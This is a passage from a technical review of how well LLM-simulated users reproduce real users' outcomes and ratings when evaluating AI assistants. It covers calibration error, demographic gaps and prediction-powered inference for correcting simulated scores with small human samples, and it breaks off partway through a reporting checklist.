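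A comparison of overall success rates can miss errors that cancel out. To detect them, Zhou and colleagues adapted a calibration error from Seshadri and colleagues, which compares success rates separately at each level of difficulty:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{sim}} - s_i^{\text{real}} \right|.$$

Here $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_i^{\text{real}}$ are the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the data. If the overall success rates with simulated and real users use the same weights, they differ by no more than the calibration error. Half of the 31 simulators had a calibration error of 12.3 points or less, so the assistant's overall success rate with each of them was within about 12.3 points of its rate with real users.

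Different groups of people had a calibration error of 8.1 points when compared with each other. As simulated customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 8.6. This comparison slightly favors the models, because their success rates are averaged over three runs and are therefore less noisy than a single group's. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the outcomes about as well as another group of people would have. It ranked only 28th on the User-Sim Index, while GPT-5.1 ranked fourth despite a calibration error of 17.2.

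*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on τ²-bench, where people had a success rate of 61%. The simulators that behaved most like people weren't consistently the best at reproducing outcomes. A Llama model playing the user came closest to the human success rate when it was given no description of the user's personality.

A builder who only needs a success rate should therefore choose the simulator whose outcomes best match those of real users. The User-Sim Index is a poor guide for this because outcomes make up only one sixth of it.

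The builder also has to decide which outcome the simulator should predict. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because customers can't see the database and the check has known faults. But a simulator that predicts the check's result perfectly could still be useless for predicting whether customers think the assistant helped them.

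Simulated ratings aren't a reliable substitute for ratings from real users. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants. On a three-option question about whether the assistant seemed human, its average was 1.11 steps higher than theirs, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the range. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

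### An attempt to fix the customer with a prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found. A new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks:

| Share of messages, except where noted | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
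| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Contains a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User's words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |

The prompt made the simulated customer less polite and less inclined to say everything at the start, but it also made the customer sound too uncertain. Emotional messages became rarer even though the prompt included instructions to express frustration.

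The rise in calibration error is less certain than it looks, because the choice of tasks alone can change the score considerably. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 18 on these 50 tasks and 10.2 on all 165. The prompt also changed many things at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one instruction. A builder could add the instructions one at a time and measure both behaviour and outcomes after each.

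### Opposite errors in the same average

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in four countries on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To choose them, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and rated each task's difficulty by its number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each of the six levels. Each participant then played the customer in four tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant, two from the harder half and two from the easier half.

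One task was Yusuf Rossi's double exchange. The researchers replaced his name with a code and removed the description of him as detail-oriented so that an assigned personality wouldn't influence the participants. The assistant had completed this task in four of the five simulated runs.

The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and averaged 50.0% with simulated customers on the same tasks, an outcome gap of 4.8 points. But the calibration error was 15.1. On the three hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

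The two published figures are enough to separate the errors by direction. If $g$ is the simulated average minus the human one, then

$$\text{overestimates} = \frac{\text{ECE} + g}{2}, \qquad \text{underestimates} = \frac{\text{ECE} - g}{2}.$$

For the US participants, overestimates contribute about 10.0 points of error and underestimates about 5.2. The hardest level makes up roughly a sixth of the data, so its error of 30.8 points contributes 5.1 of those 5.2 points. Nearly all the underestimation therefore comes from that level's three tasks, and the simulation was generally too optimistic about the other 15.

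Among speakers of Standard American English, the errors canceled almost completely. The assistant succeeded with them 50.6% of the time, within a point of the simulated average. Comparing only the averages would make the simulator look nearly perfect, but the calibration error was still 11.7.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. The simulated customers followed their instructions more exactly, so the assistant caused a larger share of the failures in their conversations. A developer who used the simulated conversations to decide what to fix could spend too much time on the assistant's execution errors and too little on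 helping it deal with unclear requests.

Some of the participants' mistakes may come from playing a role, since a customer who really wants a thermostat exchanged is less likely to forget to ask. The assistant might therefore do better than 45.2% with real customers.

### How much of the hard-task gap is chance

Five runs are too few to establish that a task is impossible for the assistant. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five runs with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Some tasks probably ended up at the hardest level through bad luck, and the assistant would have done better on them in a second set of simulated runs. This is regression to the mean, and it would produce a gap between simulated and real results on hard tasks even if simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

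Its size depends on how success rates vary across tasks. Suppose that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally common. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of

$$\frac{k + 1}{7}.$$

For a task with no successes, the expected true rate is 14%. A distribution fitted to GPT-4o's one-attempt and eight-attempt results in the original τ-bench paper gives 13%. Regression to the mean would therefore account for a little under half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks. It explains much less at the 60% level, where the expected true rate is between 57% and 60% and the rate with real people was 39.0%.

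The remaining gap at each level depends on only three tasks. Recruiting more participants would make the success rate for those tasks more precise, but it wouldn't show whether other hard tasks would give similar results.

The same effect inflates the calibration error. Under these two assumptions, even a perfect simulator would have an expected calibration error of 7 to 9 points, however many people took part. The error for speakers of Standard American English, 11.7, is not far above that. Simulated scores were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on easier ones, as Seshadri and colleagues report, but regression to the mean alone would create some of that pattern.

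In one follow-up experiment, they told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. But if all success rates are equally common, we would expect about 11 of the 18 to move after five new runs with the original prompt, so these moves could be chance. The calibration error fell for some groups and rose for others, and those changes could also be chance.

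A builder can avoid the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and measuring the success rates with a fresh set. Twenty fresh runs of each of the 18 tasks would cost about $220 at τ-bench's 2024 prices. Zhou and colleagues instead reduced the problem by averaging each task's success rate over all their simulators, so that chance results from a single simulator couldn't determine the task's difficulty. The calibration errors in the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

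### Which users the simulation misrepresents

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each group, except for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, of whom they found only 22. The last two columns below apply the formulas for overestimates and underestimates to the published results:

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error | Overestimates | Underestimates |
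|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 6 | 8 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 | 14 | 5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 | 16 | 6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 | 19 | 2 |
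| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | 11 | 8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | 11 | 5 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | 12 | 6 |

Underestimates are fairly similar across most groups, but overestimates are 5 to 7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 11 to 19 points for everyone else. A shop that relied on the simulated score would therefore overstate how well its assistant works for the people it serves worst.

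Across all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because every group had the same tasks and difficulty levels. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the assistant more often chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item or the payment method.

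The study doesn't show that dialect caused those errors. All the speakers of Standard American English in the comparison were white, and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. One way to isolate dialect would be to have the same people write each request in both varieties.

The evidence for differences by age and country is weaker. The lowest success rate, 33.4%, comes from the 22 older participants, who had about 88 conversations in total. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. A group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, so even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about five points by chance. The order of India, Kenya and Nigeria could therefore easily change in a new sample, but the gap between the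 groups of American speakers is well supported.

Giving the simulated customer a local name and a city in one of the three countries didn't reliably improve calibration. Calibration improved by 7.9 points for India, worsened by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers reassigned the difficulty levels after these runs too.

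Success rates also depend on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found rates of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models may have seen the public benchmark during training, so the highest figure might partly reflect familiarity with the tasks.

### Evidence that simulated users can rank assistants

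The most favourable evidence comes from tutoring and writing. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants for *SimulatorArena*. In about half, the assistant tutored the worker on a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write an email, a blog post or a creative piece. Workers chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards.

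Dou and colleagues then tried to reproduce those ratings without people:

1. GPT-4o read each human conversation and wrote a profile of the user, such as how long their messages were, how often they asked for explanations and how they gave feedback.
2. GPT-4o played that user in a new conversation with the same assistant and the same problem or topic.
3. A later version of GPT-4o rated the assistant in the new conversation.
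4. The researchers grouped the tutoring conversations by assistant and problem difficulty, and the writing conversations by assistant and type of document. They then compared the average simulated and human ratings of the groups.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. With profiles, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. When the model that gave the ratings read the original human tutoring conversations, the correlation was 0.83, so replacing the students with simulated ones reduced agreement fairly little.

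A tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulated user and $5.33 with a real one. For writing conversations, the costs were 10 cents and $6.50. Even the most expensive version of the simulator cost less than 3% as much as real users.

The main correlations are based on only 27 groups. If the groups were independent, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89. They aren't fully independent, because each assistant appears in three of them. The gain from profiles was statistically significant in a paired test, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

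The results also depend on how much the researchers average before comparing:

| What the ratings describe | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| One of 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| One of nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last row shows how well each simulator ranks the assistants, which matters to somebody choosing between them. In tutoring, both simulators put the nine assistants in nearly the right order, and the one without profiles did slightly better (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.88 with profiles). Swapping two pairs of neighbouring assistants in the correct order would give 0.97. With nine assistants, the difference between the two correlations is too small to favour either method.

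On writing tasks, the scores from simulated users mostly put the assistants in a different order from people's ratings. But people rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, with 51 conversations each, so the human order among those seven was largely due to chance. The simulated scores did correctly place the two Phi-3 models below the other seven. This is a reasonable result for a test meant to eliminate bad assistants, but it doesn't show whether simulated users can distinguish between good ones.

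The result in the first row is weak partly because people disagree with each other. When two people brought the same maths problem to the same assistant, they gave different ratings 85% of the time, so no simulator could predict individual ratings very well.

### Profiles that contain the answer

A more serious problem with the gain from profiles is that Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating they wanted to predict. If a bad tutor had frustrated a student, the profile could describe a student who expresses frustration. The simulated student would then complain to the same tutor, and the rating would fall. Part of the correlation could therefore come from information about the tutor in the profile.

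Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators, including SimulatorArena's, on real work sessions. They also tested this kind of mistake deliberately by rewriting profiles so that dissatisfaction with the original assistant became a permanent trait of the user. The simulated users then stayed critical even when a new assistant met their requirements, and agreement with the reference ranking of assistants fell by 0.06. The drop was small, but it shows that a profile can let one assistant's faults affect the evaluation of another.

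The results without profiles are safer evidence, because those simulators received only the problem or topic and some background. The correlation of 0.97 across nine tutors doesn't depend on profiles. A builder who wants profiles could extract them from a different conversation by the same person, preferably with a different assistant. The crowd workers averaged more than eight conversations each, so Dou and colleagues' data could be used to test this approach for many of them.

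*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the same human ratings for a narrower test. Its simulators read the real conversations and rated the assistant after each reply. The trained simulators' ratings matched the human ratings better than the prompted simulators' did. This supports using trained models as raters, but the simulators didn't write any of the users' messages.

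### Why the three studies don't contradict each other

The studies differ in what they could test:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Retail and airline service | Retail service | Tutoring and writing |
| Assistants that people used | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Main outcome | Database check | Database check | People's ratings |
| Tests the level of a score | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
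| Tests the order of assistants | No | No | Yes |

A study that tests only one assistant can find a gap between simulated and real users' outcomes, but it can't determine whether that gap would change how assistants rank. Simulated ratings can also correlate highly with real ones and still be too high or too low. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the ratings, so it would stay the same if every simulated rating were two points too high.

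Dou and colleagues' figures suggest that the simulated scores were at the wrong level. They later benchmarked 18 assistants by giving each the same set of simulated students. GPT-4o mini received an average tutoring rating of 8.56 in the simulation and 7.56 from people, while Llama 3.1 8B received 6.48 and 6.70. The order was the same, but the gap between the two assistants was 2.08 points in the simulation and 0.86 with people. Someone using the simulated scores to decide whether the better assistant was worth a higher price would overestimate the difference.

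Simulated students matched real ones less closely on final answers. People reached the right answer 79% of the time with Phi-3 medium and 65% with GPT-4 Turbo, while simulated students did better with GPT-4 Turbo (84%) than with Phi-3 medium (51%). The comparison isn't exact, because people chose their own problems and the figure for Phi-3 medium excludes conversations in which it gave away the solution immediately. But GPT-4o, which plays the student, already knows a lot of maths, so its final answer may reveal little about how well the assistant teaches. A simulator that is good enough to rank assistants by people's ratings may therefore still rank them wrongly by how much they help.

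*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) also finds that simulated users can rank assistants much as people do, even when they behave differently. In the study, 45 people each tried three assistants in a cooking simulation and ranked them. A score from simulated users agreed with 78.5% of people's preferences between pairs of assistants, although the simulated users spoke to the assistants much more often than people did. Three assistants make only three pairs, so the result could be quite different with three others.

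The error probably differs between assistants. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) replaced a generic simulated user with one designed to behave more like a person, and pass rates fell by 19% to 57%, depending on the assistant. The drop was smaller for a stronger assistant, DeepSeek V3.2. If real users have the same effect, a generic simulator would often rank assistants correctly but understate the gap between weak and strong ones. But no people took part in this comparison, so it shows only that changing the simulator affects some assistants more than others.

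To check whether their ranking of simulators depended on the assistant, Zhou and colleagues retested five of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of GPT-5.2. The order on the User-Sim Index barely changed, but GPT-3.5-turbo's calibration error fell from 33.9 points, the worst of all 31 simulators, to 10.5, the best of the five. People had used only GPT-5.2, so the second figure comes from comparing simulated customers of Gemini with human customers of GPT-5.2 and can't establish the outcome gap for Gemini. Still, the change suggests that a simulator validated with one assistant needs another check before a builder uses it to compare several.

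Testing whether simulated users rank assistants correctly requires at least two assistants, with people and simulated users bringing the same goals to each, so that the builder can see whether the simulator's errors cancel in the comparison. The number of human conversations limits the test's precision. If a shop has 200 human conversations with each assistant and success rates are near 60%, the difference between the two human success rates has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 conversations with each. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the ranking holds.

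The check should compare assistants about as similar as the ones the shop is choosing between. Simulated students could tell GPT-4o from Phi-3, but people rated those two almost three points apart in tutoring. A shop comparing two versions of its own support assistant may be looking for a difference of two or three percentage points, and none of these studies had enough human conversations to show that simulated users can detect a difference that small.

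## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

The human subset that Zhou and colleagues recommend for checking a ranking can also correct a simulated score. People and simulated users attempt the same small set of tasks, and the average difference between their results estimates the outcome gap. The builder then adjusts the score from a much larger set of simulated conversations by that amount. This removes the simulator's average error, however large. But the corrected score is more precise than the human results alone only if simulated users tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people.

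Many researchers skip the correction and rely on simulated participants in one setting after showing that they resemble people in a related one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this resemblance can't rule out bias, because even rare errors distort results if they are related to what the study measures. They cite an analysis in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but estimates from its labels were off by about 30% and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also describe a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

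### Setting up the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the claim and the largest error it can tolerate.
2. Define the set of tasks the claim is about. Draw one random sample for people to attempt and another, larger one for simulated users only.
3. Finish the simulator, including its prompt and stopping rule, using other tasks.
4. Run the finished simulator on both samples and have people attempt the first. Keep the assistant, its tools and the grader the same throughout.
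5. Compare the human and simulated results task by task.

The third step can easily go wrong, for example if a builder tries 20 simulator prompts on the tasks that people attempted and keeps the one whose score is closest to the human score. The gap on those tasks will be small partly by luck, so the correction will be too small for other tasks. To avoid this, a builder with 150 human conversations could use 50 to improve the simulator and the other 100 to measure the gap.

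A stratified sample, which takes a set number of tasks from each category, is useful when some categories are rare or difficult. The correction must weight each category by its share of all tasks. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and people attempt 50 of each. If the simulator overstates success by 10 points on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones, the correction is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 25 = 13$ points. Pooling the 100 results without weights would give 17.5.

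A builder can match simulated users to real ones by person as well as by task. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, gave each participant a simulated twin with the same demographics and stated values. In one condition, the twin talked to the same four assistants as the participant and ranked them. In the other, it ranked the participant's conversations. Only rankings from the first condition would work for a correction, because the larger simulated sample has no human conversations to rank.

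### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

A builder who sees the results first can nearly always find a reason to accept the gap. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, sets the tolerable error, $\epsilon$, beforehand and uses a rule with three possible verdicts. If $\hat{d}$ is the estimated error of the simulation and SE its standard error, the claim that the simulation is accurate enough is

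- supported if $|\hat{d}| + 1.96\,\text{SE} \leq \epsilon$,
- contradicted if $|\hat{d}| - 1.96\,\text{SE} > \epsilon$,
- unresolved otherwise.

The tolerance has to be based on the decision at stake. If it were based on the width of the confidence interval, a smaller human sample would make the simulator easier to approve, because smaller samples give wider intervals.

The rule often leaves comparisons unresolved. Zerhoudi had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared the simulated differences between countries with the real ones. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the rule supported 20% of 14,388 comparisons, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved. Approving a simulator also takes more people than many builders would expect. A simulator that disagrees with people on a quarter of the tasks needs about 380 paired tasks to pass a five-point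 tolerance, even if those disagreements cancel out and its measured error is zero.

### The basic estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages. Here the trusted measurement $Y_i$ is 1 if the assistant succeeds on task $i$ with a person and 0 if it fails, and the prediction $f_i$ is the result with a simulated user. With $n$ paired tasks and $N$ tasks that only simulated users attempt, the estimate is

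$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated score and the second is the average human-minus-simulated difference. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n}}.$$

The method assumes that both sets of tasks come from the same population and that nobody used them to build the simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. The method can't correct flaws in the human data, so if the people were playing customers, the corrected score applies to people playing customers, not to real customers.

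Suppose an assistant completes 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. On 100 further tasks, it completes 77% with simulated customers and 64% with people. The corrected estimate is

$$78\% + (64\% - 77\%) = 65\%.$$

Its precision depends on which tasks make up the 13-point gap. Suppose the two disagree on 25 of the 100 tasks, with only the simulated customer succeeding on 19 and only the person on 6. The variance of the differences is $0.25 - 0.13^2 = 0.233$, and the standard error is

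$$\sqrt{\frac{0.172}{1000} + \frac{0.233}{100}} \approx 0.050,$$

or 5.0 points. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of 4.8, so the 1,000 simulated conversations have added nothing. If the two disagree on 17 tasks, 15 one way and 2 the other, the standard error falls to 4.1.

The simulators in these two cases have identical success rates, so comparing averages can't tell them apart. If simulated and human results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 42 tasks. The first simulator disagrees with people on fewer tasks than that, so it tracks them to some extent, but not enough to make up for the noise it adds.

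The disagreements also affect whether the uncorrected score can be rejected. With a tolerance of five points, the 13-point gap is inconclusive in the first case, because the true gap could be as small as 3.5 points. In the second case the lower limit is 5.3 points, which contradicts the claim that the score is within tolerance. The simulator that tracks people better is easier to reject because the comparison measures its error more precisely.

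### The tuned version

The basic estimate always applies the simulated results at full strength. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight $\lambda$ that reduces their influence when they predict human results poorly:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{large}} - \bar{f}_{\text{paired}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}.$$

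Here $\bar{Y}$ is the success rate with people, and $\bar{f}_{\text{large}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{paired}}$ are the success rates with simulated users on the larger sample and on the paired tasks. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. In the example, tuning helps in both cases:

| | 25 disagreements | 17 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 64% (standard error 4.8) | 64% (4.8) |
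| Basic correction | 65% (5.0) | 65% (4.1) |
| Tuned correction | 64.5% (4.4) | 64.7% (3.8) |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| People needed for the tuned precision without a simulator | about 120 | nearly 160 |

The claim in *PPI++* that tuned intervals always improve on human data alone holds only for large samples, because the estimate of $\lambda$ is itself unreliable with few people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, tuning reduces the error only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.10 for $n = 100$ people and 0.24 for $n = 20$.

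They also found that using the same human results to choose $\lambda$ and to calculate the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To correct this, a builder can split the human results in half, use each half to choose $\lambda$ for the other, and average the two estimates. This raises the required correlation to 0.14 for 100 people and 0.35 for 20. The example's correlations, 0.43 and 0.63, are above both thresholds. The thresholds are only a rough guide because pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed. Even so, a builder with 20 human conversations should probably report the human average alone.

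### How many people to recruit

When there are many more simulated tasks than human ones, the tuned method reduces the number of people needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and simulated results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule and provides calculators for planning a study. To estimate a success rate near 64% to within five points, a shop would need about 350 people without a simulator, 290 with the first simulator in the example, and 215 with the second.

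Chen and colleagues found that the gains from adding simulated tasks level off when there are 10 to 20 for every human task. In the example with 17 disagreements, an unlimited supply of simulated conversations would lower the basic estimate's standard error only from 4.1 points to 3.9.

Simulation reduces the number of people needed least when failures are rare. Suppose a simulator reproduces 80% of the failures people would have and also fails on 5% of the tasks where people would succeed. If people fail on 36% of tasks, using the simulator reduces the number of people needed by about 60%. If they fail on 2%, the reduction is only 18%, because most of the simulated failures are then false alarms. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best model reduced the required number of confirmed diagnoses from 1,334 to 1,296.

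Most published gains in precision from adding simulated participants have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been. In two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain. In one setting, a model's predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have. In all these studies, models predicted people's answers or outcomes. None of the studies had simulated users converse with an assistant, where chance has more opportunities to change the result.

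*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) suggests choosing the human sample size that minimises the cost of recruiting people plus the expected cost of launching the wrong version. A larger sample is worth paying for when a mistake would be expensive, or when the new version differs a lot from those already tested with people.

### Running each simulated task several times

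Some of the disagreement between people and simulated users is due to chance. The same assistant can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so even a perfect simulator would disagree with people on some tasks.

Suppose the assistant's true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and each task's rate is the same with simulated users as with people. One simulated run and one human run would still disagree on a third of the tasks. The basic correction would be less precise than the human results alone, even though the simulator has no fault. The tuned version would reduce the number of people needed by about 11%.

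Averaging several simulated runs of each task removes some of this noise. In the same example, five runs per task raise the saving to 24% and ten raise it to 28%. More runs cannot raise it above 33%, because the single human result on each task is also partly due to chance. The saving on τ-bench probably has a similar limit, since GPT-4o's results on the same retail task often changed from run to run. The builder has to average the same number of runs on the paired tasks as on the others, or the correction will not match the score it is meant to correct.

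Persson and colleagues recommend running the simulator five to ten times per case. In their test, GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on headlines from the website Upworthy, and most of the improvement came from the first few runs. Repeated runs don't remove errors that the simulator makes every time.

### Comparing two assistants

To compare two assistants, the builder applies the same method to differences. For each task, let $D_i$ be assistant A's result minus assistant B's with people, and $G_i$ the same difference with simulated users. The corrected lead is

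$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - G_i).$$

Different people should attempt a task with each assistant, because someone who has already done it knows what the second assistant will ask.

Suppose A is the assistant from the example, and B completes 74% of the 1,000 simulated tasks, so A leads by four points. On the paired tasks, B completes 73% with simulated customers. If B completes 60% with people, the simulator overstates both assistants' completion rates by 13 points, and A's corrected lead is still four points. If B completes 68% with people, the simulator overstates B's rate by five points. A's corrected lead is then $4 + (-4 - 4) = -4$ points, so B is ahead by four.

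With 100 tasks, neither result would be conclusive. If people's results with the two assistants differed on 30 of the tasks, the lead measured with people would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Narrowing it to three points would take nearly 1,300 tasks with each assistant. A simulator reduces that number only if it predicts which tasks one assistant completes and the other doesn't. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can predict each assistant's results fairly well and still predict the difference between them badly, or the reverse. A builder therefore has to measure separately how well the simulated differences correlate with the human ones.

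Evidence from related fields suggests that only part of a simulator's error cancels when results are compared. In Zerhoudi's survey data, 58% of the variation in error was common to all six models, and about two thirds of that common part was the same in every country. The part that was the same in every country cancelled when Zerhoudi compared countries, but the average error fell only from 19.9 points for a single country's answers to 16.6 points for differences between countries. These proportions may not hold for comparisons between assistants.

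Persson and colleagues' headline data come closer to a comparison of two products. In 417 experiments, people clicked on headlines phrased as questions 0.116 percentage points less often than on the alternatives. GPT-4o mini predicted a difference in the same direction, but of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the actual size. The researchers then used human data to learn how to convert the model's predictions into click rates. They report that, with their two most flexible methods, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the converted estimates, 0.079 and 0.072 points, were still about a third too small.

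Their conversion also assumes that a given simulated result corresponds to the same human result for both versions, which is a stronger assumption than the paired correction makes. It can easily fail if an assistant is good at something that only simulated users reward. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), which tested methods for inferring a user's preferred writing style, gives a likely example. Simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made them easier to infer, but the methods brought no clear benefit with people. A team that has corrected its simulator for last year's assistant therefore still needs people to try the new assistant.

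### Using several simulator models

Success rates in Seshadri and colleagues' tests differed by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the customer, so a result from a single model may depend heavily on that choice. Running several models shows how much the results vary. Averaging their results for each task also reduces errors peculiar to one model, and the average may predict human results better than a single model would.

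The models share many of their faults, however, so the spread between them is not a margin of error for the human rate. Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among the six models could identify wrong estimates. Disagreement was higher for a wrong estimate than for an acceptable one 87% of the time for differences between countries, but 71% of the time for single countries (chance would be 50%). Of the comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were wrong. After Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still wrong.

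Disagreement among simulators is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to test with people. A builder can give tasks on which the simulators disagree a higher chance of entering the human sample, as long as every task has some chance and the analysis weights the results to account for the unequal chances. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) provide GLIDE, a free software library that includes such sampling methods along with the basic and tuned estimates.

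A simulator that reproduces success rates well isn't necessarily the best one to combine with a small human sample. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench for its trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But calibration error doesn't measure how often simulated users and people get the same result on the same task, which determines the gain in precision.

### When each person completes several tasks

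The standard errors so far treat every human conversation as independent. Studies often have each participant complete several tasks, and an impatient person may cause failures in all of them. If each person completes $m$ tasks and the results have a correlation of $\rho$ within a person, the variance of the human average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

*A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, planned for this by assuming a correlation of 0.20 among each participant's five rounds of chat, which gives a factor of 1.8. Suppose 20 people had completed the 100 paired tasks in the example, five each, and the human-minus-simulated differences had the same correlation. The standard error with 17 disagreements would rise from 4.1 points to 5.4. Recruiting 100 people for one task each would avoid this increase, but it usually costs more.

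Chen and colleagues note that the theory of prediction-powered inference mostly assumes independent data. A practical alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the estimate each time. It should draw whole participants, with all their conversations. The resulting intervals omit variation from anything the bootstrap holds fixed. *CUEing User Simulators*, for example, resampled tasks but kept the same three sets of simulated runs, so its intervals don't include the variation that new runs would add.

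### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a corrected score only if the report includes the following:

- **Claim:** the exact claim, the tolerable error and the rule for rejecting it, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
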